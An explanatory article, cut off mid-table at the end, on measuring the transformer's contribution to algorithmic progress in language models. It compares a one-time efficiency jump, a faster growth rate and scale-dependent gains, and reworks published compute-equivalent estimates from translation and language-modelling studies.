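# The transformer's contribution to algorithmic progress: a one-time gain or faster growth

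## What the transformer replaced and how its advantage is measured

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Until 2017 the standard language models were recurrent networks, usually long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read text one token at a time. That year *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which replaces recurrence with a mechanism called attention, and tested it on machine translation. Within a few years the transformer had displaced the LSTM in language modelling too, partly because it reached the same performance with less training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training).

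Suppose the transformer's saving was tenfold, though the real figure is disputed. The field may have moved ahead once by a factor of ten and then continued at its old pace, or it may have begun to move faster, so that the gain kept growing beyond tenfold.

The answer matters because forecasters use past progress to estimate how much AI software improves when researchers put in more effort. If much of the past gain came from one discovery, there is less reason to expect more effort to keep producing gains at the same rate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, writes in its Gradient Updates newsletter that automated AI research could speed itself up if doubling research effort more than doubles software efficiency. Below that threshold, the feedback loop dies out.

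### How an LSTM reads a sentence

An LSTM first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called an embedding. At position t it computes a hidden state h_t from the embedding of token t and the previous hidden state h_(t−1). It also carries a memory cell c_t, which it updates like this:

c_t = f_t · c_(t−1) + i_t · g_t

Here g_t is candidate new content, and f_t and i_t are "gates", learned functions with values between 0 and 1. The forget gate f_t sets how much of the old memory stays, and the input gate i_t sets how much new content enters. A third gate controls how much of the cell passes into h_t, which the network uses to predict the next token.

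To predict "are" rather than "is" in the sentence "The keys that she left on the table are missing", an LSTM has to retain the information that the subject is plural. "Keys" enters at step 2, and the information has to survive six more updates before it is used at step 8. A forget gate close to 1 helps preserve it, but the whole history still has to fit into vectors of fixed size. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) seems to show the effect of this limit in a comparison of LSTMs and transformers trained on the same web text. At equal parameter counts, the LSTMs did as well as the transformers on tokens early in the context but worse on later ones.

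The chain of hidden states also slows training. The whole sentence is available during training, so a computer can compute the embeddings of all ten words at once. But it has to compute the hidden states in order, because h_2 depends on h_1, h_3 depends on h_2, and so on, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. Backpropagation (the pass that works out how to adjust the network's parameters) has the same problem. Training time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, however many processors are free. Engineers can process many separate texts in parallel, though Vaswani and colleagues point out that memory limits how many when the texts are long.

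### How self-attention reads it

In a transformer each position produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the network takes the dot product of its query with the key of every position, which gives a score for each pair. It divides the scores by √d_k, where d_k is the length of the key vectors, because large scores would make learning slow. A softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole computation is

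Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) · V

A language model also masks later positions, so that it can't look at the token it has to predict. In the example, position 8 ("table") can put a large weight directly on position 2 ("keys"), without six updates in between. And since no position has to wait for another position's output from the same layer, the hardware can compute all of them in one go. (The layers themselves still run one after another. Attention also ignores word order, so the network adds a signal for position to each embedding.)

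Self-attention compares every pair of tokens, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. Vaswani and colleagues put the operations in a self-attention layer at the order of n²·d, where n is the number of tokens and d is the width of the vectors, against n·d² for a recurrent layer. Attention therefore takes fewer operations only when n is smaller than d. Their base model had d = 512. Ignoring constant factors, attention at that width takes about an eighth as many operations as recurrence on a 64-token sentence, and about eight times as many on a 4,096-token document.

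### Fewer operations, or busier chips

A transformer can be more efficient than an LSTM in two ways, which people often conflate. It may need fewer operations to reach the same performance. It may also keep parallel chips busier, which saves time without changing the number of operations. If two networks each need 10^18 operations of training compute, and one runs the chips at 40% of their peak speed while the other runs them at 10%, the second takes four times as long to train.

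Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that FlashAttention, a later technique for running attention on GPUs (the chips that do most AI training), cuts running time and energy without changing the number of operations. It therefore falls outside their measure of progress. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, list it among the advances that make training more efficient at every scale.

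The confusion between saving operations and saving time goes back to the original transformer paper. Its table gives training costs in FLOPs (floating-point operations), which Vaswani and colleagues estimated by multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and each GPU's estimated sustained speed, rather than by counting operations. For the base model, 12 hours on eight GPUs at 9.5 trillion operations per second comes to about 3.3 × 10^18 operations. If a recurrent competitor's chips ran at half the assumed speed, this method would give twice its true operation count, and the transformer would appear to save operations when it had only saved time. Sanderson and colleagues call parallelism the transformer's key benefit, but they take its compute saving from this table.

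Better use of hardware made much larger training runs practical, but when training is measured in operations, most of that benefit probably counts as growth in compute and very little as better algorithms.

Recurrent models needn't be slow or wasteful. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) studied a redesigned LSTM that trains in parallel and whose compute grows only linearly with text length. Across 672 training runs, with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters, it needed fewer operations than a transformer of the Llama 2 design to reach the same performance. The comparison may favor the xLSTM, because the researchers include its developers and the default text length of 8,192 tokens is long enough that the quadratic growth in the transformer's compute puts it at a disadvantage. The classic LSTM is still the relevant comparison for the transformer's advantage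 in 2017.

### Training compute, loss and the power law

For most purposes a short formula gives the training compute C:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues derive the 6 as follows. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token when the network makes a prediction, which is 2 operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much, which adds 4. As a check, Chinchilla, a model that the AI laboratory DeepMind presented in 2022, had 70 billion parameters and saw 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 5.9 × 10^23 operations.

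The formula leaves out the quadratic part of attention. In a standard transformer of width d processing n tokens, that part adds a fraction of about n/(12d) to the operation count. For a width of 1,600, this is 5% at 1,024 tokens and 43% at 8,192. Beck and colleagues therefore count operations exactly.

Each weight in a classic LSTM also does about one multiplication and one addition per token, so the same rule of thumb roughly applies. An LSTM and a transformer of equal size therefore use about the same compute per token on short texts. If the transformer needs less compute overall, it must learn more from each operation.

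The usual measure of performance is the loss, L. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a 1-in-20 chance would have a loss of about 3.0. No model can reach zero, because text is partly unpredictable. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced Chinchilla, splits the loss into three terms:

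L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, the entropy of the text. The term with N is the penalty for a network of limited size, and the term with D is the penalty for limited training. The reducible loss is the total loss minus E, the part that better training can remove.

To get from here to a law in compute alone, substitute D = C/(6N) and look for the N that gives the lowest loss for a fixed C. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works through the calculus, and the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). Putting that back in, both penalty terms shrink at the same rate, which leaves

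L − E = K · C^(−a), with a = αβ/(α+β)

The constant K sets the height of the curve, and the scaling exponent a sets how fast the reducible loss falls as compute grows. On logarithmic axes, the plot of reducible loss against compute is a straight line with slope −a. With Chinchilla's fitted values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the exponent is 0.154, so ten times more compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss.

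These numbers don't transfer well between studies. Gundlach and colleagues got an exponent of 0.093 for their own transformers, with a different dataset and a different tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). At that rate, tenfold compute removes only 19% of the loss above E. Comparing two architectures by their exponents therefore makes sense only when both were trained on the same data with the same tokenizer. E is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues use 1.9, and the earlier fits they cite range from 1.68 to 2.01. In the tests in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the Chinchilla formula predicted the loss of larger runs less accurately the further their compute exceeded that of the runs used to fit it.

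### The compute-equivalent gain

A difference in loss is hard to interpret on its own, so researchers translate it into compute. If the old method needs 100 units of compute to reach some loss and the new method needs 20, the compute-equivalent gain is 100/20 = 5×. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the measure for techniques that developers apply after training, such as teaching a finished model to use a web browser. Others then applied it to training methods. With a 5× gain, a developer can reach the same loss with a fifth of the compute, or use all 100 units on the new method and do as well as the old one would have done with more compute. Epoch AI uses the term "effective compute" for compute multiplied by the gain.

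Gundlach and colleagues write the gain as a function f(C), where the new method with C/f(C) units of compute matches the old method with C units. In the example, f(100) = 5. But f(100,000) may be different, so any quoted gain should come with the loss or compute budget at which it was measured. If the old method levels off before it reaches the target loss, the gain is undefined because no amount of compute would get the old method there.

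Because scaling exponents are small, modest differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. If a new method has 10% less reducible loss than the old one at the same budget, the old method needs (1/0.9)^(1/a) times as much compute to match it, where a is the old method's scaling exponent. That is 2.0× if a is 0.154 and 3.1× if a is 0.093. An error of a few percent in the measured loss, or a small error in E, is magnified in the same way.

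### From a total gain to a doubling time

Estimates of progress over many years usually come as doubling times. A total gain of G over T years contains log₂(G) doublings, so

doubling time = T / log₂(G), and yearly gain = G^(1/T)

A 5× gain over three years is a doubling every 15.5 months, or 1.71× a year. In their summary of *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is 2.8× a year, with a range of 1.8× to 5.3×. At the central rate, a tenfold saving in compute equals about 27 months of progress.

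A doubling time depends on the period it covers. Gundlach and colleagues cite the 8-month doubling time alongside a total gain of 22,000× between 2012 and 2023. But 22,000× is 14.4 doublings, which would take 9.6 years at 8 months each. Over the full 11 years, the same gain gives a doubling time of about 9.2 months.

A doubling time is also only an average. Suppose a field gains 10× in one year of a decade and nothing in the other nine. The formula gives a doubling time of 3.0 years and a yearly gain of 1.26×, the same as for a field that improved by 26% every year. Researchers need data from the years in between to tell these two histories apart.

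## Three kinds of change: in level, in growth rate and in response to compute

Let A stand for software efficiency (the capability obtained per unit of compute) and t for the number of years since the transformer appeared in 2017. If efficiency had been growing by a steady percentage each year, its natural logarithm followed a straight line:

log A = a + gt

Here a is the level in 2017 and g is the yearly growth. The scaling exponents a_T and a_L are different quantities from a. The transformer may have raised a, raised g, or made the line depend on the size of the training budget.

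### The definitions

A level jump adds a constant from 2017 on:

log A = a + gt + J

For a tenfold saving, J = ln 10 ≈ 2.3. Efficiency rises once and then improves by the same percentage each year as before. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) in effect assumes this form when estimating the transformer's contribution. Its equation multiplies the reducible loss of every transformer by the same constant, whatever the model's size or date.

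A growth-rate change replaces g with g + Δ:

log A = a + (g + Δ)t

An increase in the growth rate brings no gain on the first day, but the gain compounds. If the doubling time of efficiency falls from 12 months to 8, the original growth rate is g = 0.69 per year and the increase is Δ = 0.35. Efficiency is then 2× what the old trend would have given after two years, and 4× after four.

A change in response to compute adds a term that depends on the budget:

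log A = a + gt + k · log(C/C0)

The simplest kind of scale-dependent gain is (C/C0)^k, where C is the compute spent on training with the new method and C0 is the budget at which the new and old methods do equally well. The exponent k sets how fast the gain grows with compute. With k = 0.3, every tenfold increase in the budget doubles the gain, because 10^0.3 ≈ 2.

Below C0 the extra term is negative, so the new method does worse than the old one. Sanderson and colleagues saw something like this when they trained small language models of two sizes. Advances they class as compute-dependent hurt performance at the smaller size and made roughly no difference at the larger one. They class the transformer as compute-dependent too. They add that low and high compute lie on a continuum, with no single threshold at which the benefit begins.

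The value of k follows from the scaling exponents. A transformer's reducible loss falls as C^(−a_T), and an LSTM's falls as C^(−a_L). To match a transformer trained with C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(a_T/a_L). Dividing by C gives the gain, which is proportional to C^(a_T/a_L − 1), so

k = a_T/a_L − 1

Gundlach and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.093 and 0.067, which give k ≈ 0.39. If C is instead the old method's budget, as in their function f(C), the same algebra gives k = 1 − a_L/a_T ≈ 0.28. The examples below use k = 0.3.

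### What each predicts when budgets stand still or rise

The table shows how far efficiency is above the old trend in three different years. The assumptions are a tenfold jump, a fall in doubling time from 12 to 8 months, and k = 0.3 with a 2017 budget of 1,000 × C0.

| Change in 2017 | Same budget every year: 2017, 2020, 2023 | Budget grows fourfold a year: 2017, 2020, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Level jump | 10×, 10×, 10× | 10×, 10×, 10× |
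| Growth-rate change | 1×, 2.8×, 8× | 1×, 2.8×, 8× |
| Change in response to compute | 7.9×, 7.9×, 7.9× | 7.9×, 28×, 96× |

To a developer with a fixed budget, a change in response to compute looks the same as a jump in level, unless that budget is C0, in which case the developer sees no change. A developer whose budget keeps rising sees a jump followed by faster growth.

The faster growth is easy to derive. Suppose compute grows by a factor m each year, so that C = C_2017 · m^t. Then

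k · log(C/C0) = k · log(C_2017/C0) + t · k · log m

The first term on the right is constant, so it looks like J. The second grows in proportion to time, so it looks like Δ, with Δ = k · log m. Exponentiating Δ gives m^k, so one unchanging invention appears to multiply efficiency by m^k every year. With k = 0.3 and m = 4, that factor is 4^0.3 = 1.52, so efficiency appears to grow about 52% a year even with no new inventions since 2017.

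This gain shows up in the statistics as algorithmic progress because researchers rarely observe A directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers usually estimate A as the growth in capability that compute doesn't account for, much as economists estimate productivity. They usually assume that capability equals A times compute, C. If capability actually grows as C^(1+k), dividing by C leaves C^k, which keeps rising as long as compute budgets do.

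A February 2026 essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, makes the same point with a thought experiment. Suppose the transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018 compute budgets and 10N times as efficient at 2025 budgets, and no other algorithm changes between those years. The usual method would give an extra tenfold gain in algorithmic progress over the seven years. (The essay calls this 50% a year, but tenfold over seven years is 39% a year.) If compute grows fourfold a year, a k of only 0.24 is enough to produce the tenfold gain.

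Gundlach and colleagues find an effect of this size in their own extrapolation. They take a series of transformers that share one design, with compute growing 4.1-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate for notable models. The series appears to gain about 63% a year in efficiency when measured against LSTMs, but it is always twice as efficient as a plain transformer. The researchers suggest that algorithmic progress may look so smooth because compute grows steadily, rather than because inventions arrive steadily.

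The effect can just as well be counted as faster growth in compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with small budgets catch up with the frontier, treats a change in scaling exponent as equivalent to multiplying the growth rate of compute investment by a factor, written here as 1 + k. With k = 0.3 and compute growing 4× a year, effective compute grows 4^1.3 = 6.1× a year, or 4 × 1.52.

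How much this matters in practice depends on the fixed compute budget one chooses. Forethought, a research organisation, compares two cases in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolations. Along the historical path of rising compute, efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10^18 operations, it improved 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the transformer, so the slower figure isn't a steady rate either.

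Cunningham and colleagues also consider an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) · T, where A measures the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. When A is larger than T, capability equals T². Quadrupling compute then raises capability sixteenfold, and half of that gain on a logarithmic scale looks like better algorithms. If compute is fixed, however, improving the algorithms further does not raise capability.

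### Why a jump is hard to tell from faster growth

Suppose efficiency doubled every 12 months before 2017. The transformer could have brought a one-time 10× jump and left the doubling time at 12 months. It could instead have brought no jump but cut the doubling time to 8 months, which adds half a doubling a year. A factor of ten is log₂(10) = 3.32 doublings, so efficiency would be the same in both cases after 3.32/0.5 = 6.6 years.

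In 2023, six years after the switch, the jump gives a total gain of 10 × 2^6 = 640× and faster growth gives 2^9 = 512×. The average doubling times are 7.7 and 8.0 months, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in Ho and colleagues' estimate.

The difference is just as small in the raw data. 640 is 25% more than 512, and with a scaling exponent of 0.093, 25% more compute lowers the reducible loss by only about 2%. The choice of dataset or tokenizer could easily hide a difference that small. But by 2030 the field would be about 90× above the old trend if growth had become faster, compared with 10× if there had been only a jump.

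### Which observations could separate them

The histories differ most at the start. One year after the switch, efficiency is 10 times the old trend if there was a jump, but only 1.4 times the old trend if growth became faster. This sevenfold difference in compute corresponds to about 17% of the reducible loss, which should be detectable in a careful comparison. Models trained in 2017 and 2018 are therefore more useful for this question than a much larger number of models from 2023.

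Data from around the switch are thin. Ho and colleagues call their data before 2017 relatively sparse and their test for a change in growth rate statistically under-powered. Over short periods, one unusual model can also distort the estimated rate of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines scores from many tests into one capability scale, gives a recent example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Naively extrapolating from that month gives an improvement of 5^12, or about 240 million times, per year.

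The same paper simulated how well its method could detect a future acceleration, assuming 40 to 120 new models a year and a trend that became 2.5 or 5 times as steep. Ho and colleagues had about 231 usable models from 2012 to 2023, or roughly 21 a year, and a fall in doubling time from 12 to 8 months makes the trend only 1.5 times as steep. Detecting such a change in the historical data is therefore considerably harder than detecting the simulated accelerations.

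Results from early models aren't enough to distinguish a level jump from a change in response to compute, because the latter also produces an immediate gain if budgets in 2017 were above C0. To distinguish them, researchers have to train models with the old and new methods at several fixed compute budgets. Suppose the new method is 5× as efficient at 10^16 operations. After a level jump, it would also be 5× as efficient at 10^18. If it is 20× as efficient there, the gain has grown fourfold while compute has grown a hundredfold, so k = log 4 / log 100 = 0.30.

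But two budgets give only an average value of k, and the true value may vary. Gundlach and colleagues calculated what developers gained by switching from Kaplan and colleagues' rule for dividing compute between model size and data to the Chinchilla rule. As the budget grows, the difference between the two rules first shrinks and then widens. From about 10^23 operations, the gain rises roughly as C^0.5. Anyone who compared the rules only at small budgets would have concluded that the gain shrinks as compute grows.

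Detecting a change in growth rate requires a different experiment, which compares training recipes from many years at the same compute budget. Researchers could train the best recipes of 2013, 2015 and 2017 with 10^18 operations each, then do the same for 2019, 2021 and 2023. If progress is faster within the transformer era than within the LSTM era, the growth rate has changed. The comparison has to exclude the step from the last LSTM to the first transformer, or a one-time jump could be mistaken for faster growth.

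Published results are a poor substitute for such experiments because larger budgets and better algorithms arrived together. Ho and colleagues name this as a limitation of their work. Their preferred equation has fixed scaling exponents, but equations that let the exponents differ or change over time predicted held-out models nearly as well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has the same problem with newer models. Grouped by training compute, these models gained between 0.1 and 1.6 capability units a year, with no clear pattern by budget. The researchers left the question of whether gains depend on scale to future work because they had too little data.

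### When adoption is slow

Developers adopt a new architecture over years, not on the single date assumed so far. If a share s of new models uses the transformer, average log efficiency is a + gt + s·J. Suppose J corresponds to a tenfold gain and s rises evenly from 0 to 1 over five years. The average then gains an extra 58% a year during those five years, and growth returns to its old rate afterward. Anyone who measured only those five years would report a change in growth rate.

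The entire gain still comes from the transformer. If all invention had stopped in 2017 and developers had only kept adopting what already existed, the average would have risen just the same. The best model of each year is a clearer measure, because adoption by a single laboratory is enough to change it. Averages over many models are more affected by gradual adoption. The dataset of Ho and colleagues contains 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks.

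In practice, developers also improve an architecture while they adopt it, and those improvements are new work. To separate the effect of adoption cleanly from that of the improvements, researchers can retrain the original design with a modern compute budget and then add the later changes.

### When one invention makes others possible

Some later inventions would have had no use without the transformer. Rotary position encodings, for instance, improve the position signal that attention needs but an LSTM doesn't. Crediting the transformer with all such inventions would misstate its contribution to progress.

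Suppose the transformer alone gives 5×, and a later idea doubles the efficiency of a transformer but does nothing for an LSTM. Together they give 10×. Taking away the later idea loses a factor of 2, and taking away the transformer loses the full factor of 10. Credits of 2× and 10× multiply to 20×, which is twice the gain that actually occurred. One remedy is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each contribution over every order in which the parts could arrive. On a logarithmic scale it assigns about 7.1× to the transformer and 1.4× to the later idea, and these multiply to 10×. (Ho and colleagues use Shapley values to divide progress between compute and algorithms.)

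Gundlach and colleagues show that such overcounting occurs with real components. When they changed four parts of a modern transformer back to older designs, the product of the separate estimates was a 3.55× loss, but the measured combined loss was only 1.33×. For the whole path from LSTM to modern transformer, the product was a 21.7× gain, but the measured gain was 7.9×. They attribute this to parts that were developed to work together failing badly when only one of them is old, which makes each part's contribution look larger than it was.

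Dividing credit fairly doesn't show whether progress became faster. To measure that, we count the later idea as new output, because someone had to find it after 2017 and it improves results at a fixed budget. The transformer raised the growth rate only if ideas for improving transformers came faster, or were better, than ideas for improving LSTMs would have been. Beck and colleagues' redesigned LSTM suggests that researchers hadn't run out of ways to improve recurrent networks. If the new ideas improved results at the old rate, Δ is zero, even if they all depend on attention.

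### When an invention makes larger budgets worth spending

Ho and colleagues say their estimate may understate the transformer's importance if the architecture is also a "convenient vehicle" for using compute productively. Developers may have spent more on compute because a transformer can use parallel chips well and keeps improving as its budget grows.

Suppose compute would have grown threefold a year with LSTMs but grew fourfold a year with transformers, and let k = 0.3. (The threefold figure is invented, since nobody knows how fast budgets would have grown.) Effective compute, measured in LSTM terms, would have grown 3× a year with LSTMs but grew 4 × 1.52 = 6.1× a year with transformers. Of the twofold difference, a factor of 1.52 comes from the transformer's response to compute and a factor of 1.33 from extra spending.

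Historically, the transformer deserves credit for both the 1.52 and the extra spending, but only the 1.52 is a gain in software efficiency, and even that required rising budgets. The extra spending should count as compute, because an analyst who multiplies growth in compute by growth in efficiency would otherwise count it twice.

Larger compute budgets may also lead to new inventions. Forethought's essay describes a pool of possible inventions that changes over time, with some becoming discoverable only once budgets are large enough. A method that gives a 3× gain at today's budgets might give 100× at larger ones, where even a clumsy implementation would beat a well-tuned older method. Growth in compute may therefore have contributed as much as the transformer to some inventions made after 2017.

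Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the field may have found algorithms that help more at large compute budgets because budgets were growing. Without that growth, researchers would have had little reason to look for such algorithms and no way to confirm that they worked. If so, the historical value of k partly reflects what researchers chose to look for, and a field with static budgets might have found more inventions that work equally well at small scale.

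## Estimates of the gain from published results

Published estimates of the transformer's compute-equivalent gain range from about 7× to 61×. Researchers calculated them from published results rather than from training runs designed for the comparison. Much of the spread comes from which older system the transformer is compared with. Some of the older systems weren't recurrent, and several were ensembles rather than single networks.

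### Translation: 61× against a system from 2014

The highest figure comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). Hernandez and Brown measured how much less compute newer networks need to match an older result, mainly in image recognition but also in English-to-French translation. For translation, they compared the base transformer of 2017 with Seq2Seq, a recurrent system from 2014. The usual measure of translation quality is BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine translation overlaps with human ones. OpenAI, where both researchers worked, lists 34.8 as the score to match.

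Seq2Seq took about 4.0 × 10^19 operations to train, and the base transformer took 3.3 × 10^18 for its full run. The transformer's developers told Hernandez and Brown that it had reached Seq2Seq's level about 20% of the way through. The gain is therefore

4.0 × 10^19 / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10^18) = 61

Comparing full runs would give only 12×. The other factor of five comes from counting the transformer's compute only up to the point where it matched Seq2Seq's performance. This fits the definition of a compute-equivalent gain, but Seq2Seq's compute is counted for its whole run, including whatever its developers used for the last small improvements. Hernandez and Brown point out the same problem in their image recognition result. Their baseline, the 2012 network AlexNet, reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its developers had stopped then, the measured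 gain would have been 30× instead of 44×.

The Seq2Seq baseline was also an ensemble, according to OpenAI's list. An ensemble averages the predictions of separately trained networks. If it had five members, for example, training one of them would have taken 8 × 10^18 operations. Dividing 61 by five wouldn't correct for this, though, because a single network would also have scored lower, and the transformer would have reached that lower score sooner.

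Translation with recurrent networks also improved a lot between 2014 and 2017, most notably when researchers added attention. Vaswani and colleagues note that before their paper, almost everyone who used attention combined it with a recurrent network. The 61× therefore covers three years of progress in translation, or a doubling about every 6 months, of which the transformer was only the last step.

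Hernandez and Brown also compared the transformer with a much later recurrent system, GNMT, which Google's researchers presented in 2016. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) describes GNMT as an eight-layer encoder and an eight-layer decoder built from LSTM cells. Training it to translate English to French took 1.4 × 10^20 operations. The big model, the larger of the two original transformers, took 2.3 × 10^19 operations and matched GNMT's performance about 68% of the way through training, which gives a gain of 9×. This comparison is a much better guide to how much the transformer improved on the recurrent networks of its day.

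### The cost table in the original paper

Sanderson and colleagues put the gain at 20–50×, using the table of scores and training compute in the original transformer paper. They describe 7.7 × 10^19 operations as the training compute of the best English-to-French system without a transformer. Dividing this by the base transformer's 3.3 × 10^18 gives 23×. Dividing another system's 1.2 × 10^21 operations by the big transformer's 2.3 × 10^19 gives 52×.

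Both older systems are ensembles of ConvS2S, a convolutional network from May 2017. ConvS2S applies filters to short runs of neighbouring words, so it has no recurrence and can already train in parallel. The 20–50× range therefore does not estimate the transformer's advantage over LSTMs. The lower figure also contains a slip, because 7.7 × 10^19 is the training compute for English to German in the table of Vaswani and colleagues. On English to French, the base transformer scored 38.1, below every older system with a reported score, so its compute-equivalent gain against them is undefined.

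Redoing the division for recurrent and convolutional systems, with and without ensembles, gives these ratios:

| Older system | Task and transformer | Against one network | Against an ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (recurrent) | English–German, base | 7.0× | 55× |
| ConvS2S (convolutional) | English–German, base | 2.9× | 23× |
| GNMT (recurrent) | English–French, big | 6.1× | 48× |
| ConvS2S (convolutional) | English–French, big | 6.5× | 52× |

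The transformer used 6 to 7 times less compute than a single GNMT model. On English to French, it used 4.3 and 5.2 times less than two other recurrent systems in the same table. Hernandez and Brown's 9× is the 6.1× in the third row divided by 0.68, because the transformer matched GNMT's performance before the end of its training run.

The ensembles raise the ratio about eightfold because they take about eight times as much compute to train. *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017), the ConvS2S paper, reports ensembles of eight models. With the extra compute, GNMT's English–German score rose only from 24.6 to 26.3, and that of ConvS2S only from 25.2 to 26.4. A fairer test would have used the eightfold compute to train one larger network for longer, which might well have beaten the ensemble.

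The ensembles are still useful, however, because a comparison with a single GNMT measures only the base transformer's saving in compute and leaves out its better translations. The transformer scored 27.3 on English to German and the single GNMT scored 24.6, so seven times is roughly the gain at GNMT's level. At the transformer's own level the gain could be much larger, since even the GNMT ensemble, with 55 times the transformer's compute, scored lower. The published results don't show how much larger, because they don't include a single GNMT trained with nearly that much compute.

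The 48× and 52× ratios are also uncertain because "Attention Is All You Need" gives the big transformer's English–French score as 41.8 in the abstract and table but as 41.0 in the text of the results. The GNMT and ConvS2S ensembles scored 41.2 and 41.3. If 41.0 is correct, the transformer matched neither ensemble, and both ratios have to be dropped.

The ratios also depend on the chip speeds that Vaswani and colleagues assumed. A rough check is possible for the base transformer, which had 65 million parameters and trained for 100,000 steps, each covering about 25,000 source tokens and 25,000 target tokens. The encoder processes the source tokens and the decoder processes the target tokens, so a typical parameter handles about 25,000 tokens per step, or 2.5 billion in total. The rule C ≈ 6ND then gives 9.8 × 10^17 operations, which is 30% of the figure in the table.

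If GNMT's chips also ran at about 30% of their assumed speed, the two errors cancel and the 7× estimate is right. If they ran at 15%, the true saving in operations was about 3.5×. Recurrent networks tend to keep chips less busy than transformers do, so 7× seems more likely to overstate the saving than to understate it.

The convolutional rows bear on a slightly different question, which is how much the field would have lost without the transformer. On English to German, a single ConvS2S already scored higher than a single GNMT with 2.4 times less compute, a month before the transformer paper appeared. Against that alternative, the base transformer's saving was 2.9×. (On English to French, ConvS2S cost slightly more than GNMT, so its advantage wasn't consistent.)

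### Language modelling: 7.2× from 231 models

Ho and colleagues estimated the gain statistically, for language modelling instead of translation. Their equation predicts a model's loss from its parameters, its training tokens and its publication date. To isolate the transformer, they added one term:

L = σ(γ) · (A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β) for transformers

L = A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β for all other models

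N_eff and D_eff are the numbers of parameters and tokens, scaled up for the general algorithmic progress made by the publication date. The function σ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ)) lies between 0 and 1. Ho and colleagues chose it to make the equation easier to fit, but it also rules out any estimate in which transformers do worse.

The fit puts σ(γ) at about 0.954, so a transformer has 4.6% less reducible loss than another model of the same size, data and date (95% interval 3.0% to 7.0%). The main equation has no irreducible term E, because E couldn't be estimated reliably from the data, so "reducible loss" here is effectively the whole loss. At a loss of 3.0, the transformer's advantage is 0.14.

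To convert this into compute, Ho and colleagues calculated the predicted loss of a transformer and a non-transformer with the same N and D, then worked out how much N and D would have to change to produce the same difference in loss. Repeating the fit on 100 random resamples of the data gave a median gain of 7.2× at 10^25 operations, with a 95% interval of 3.3× to 45.7×.

The gain is this large because the fitted scaling exponents are small, at 0.079 for parameters and 0.029 for data. They combine to an exponent of 0.021 for compute when N and D are in the best proportion, which gives a gain of (1/0.954)^(1/0.021), or about 9×. This is close to the published median, which comes from many fits rather than one set of values. With an exponent of 0.05, the same 4.6% would correspond to a gain of only 2.6×.

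The exponent also partly explains why the interval is so wide. If it had exactly the value that turns 4.6% into 7.2×, the interval for the loss would translate into a gain of 3.6× to 21×. Uncertainty about the exponents must account for most of the gap between 21× and 45.7×.

At 10^22 operations the estimate is 6.6×. A rise from 6.6× to 7.2× over a thousandfold increase in compute corresponds to k ≈ 0.013, compared with 0.28 to 0.39 from Gundlach and colleagues' exponents. The equation gives every transformer the same percentage advantage, whatever its size, so the small rise isn't evidence that the gain hardly depends on scale. The rise probably comes from the changing balance between the equation's two terms. The data term shrinks more slowly than the other, so it makes up more of the loss at large budgets, and offsetting a fixed percentage of it takes more compute.

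### From 7× to a fifth of all progress

Ho and colleagues compare the transformer's gain with their estimate of all algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023, which is about 22,000×. They round both numbers and take logarithms, because gains multiply:

log 7 / log 20,000 = 1.95 / 9.90 ≈ 20%

Twenty percent of nine years is 1.8 years, which the paper describes as nearly two years of progress. The doubling time gives about the same answer, because 7.2× is 2.8 doublings, which take 23 months at 8 months each.

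The 20% is a share of algorithmic progress only. In the same study, growth in compute accounts for 60–95% of the improvement in language models' performance. The share is also as uncertain as the gain, since putting 3.3× and 45.7× into the formula gives 12% and 39%, or between one and three and a half years of progress. The formula's denominator is extrapolated, because Ho and colleagues never directly observed a gain of even 10,000× in their data.

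They later revised these figures for the version that appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. All of them went up:

| | Earlier version (95% intervals) | NeurIPS version (90% intervals) |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in reducible loss | 4.6% (3.0–7.0%) | 5.4% (3.8–6.9%) |
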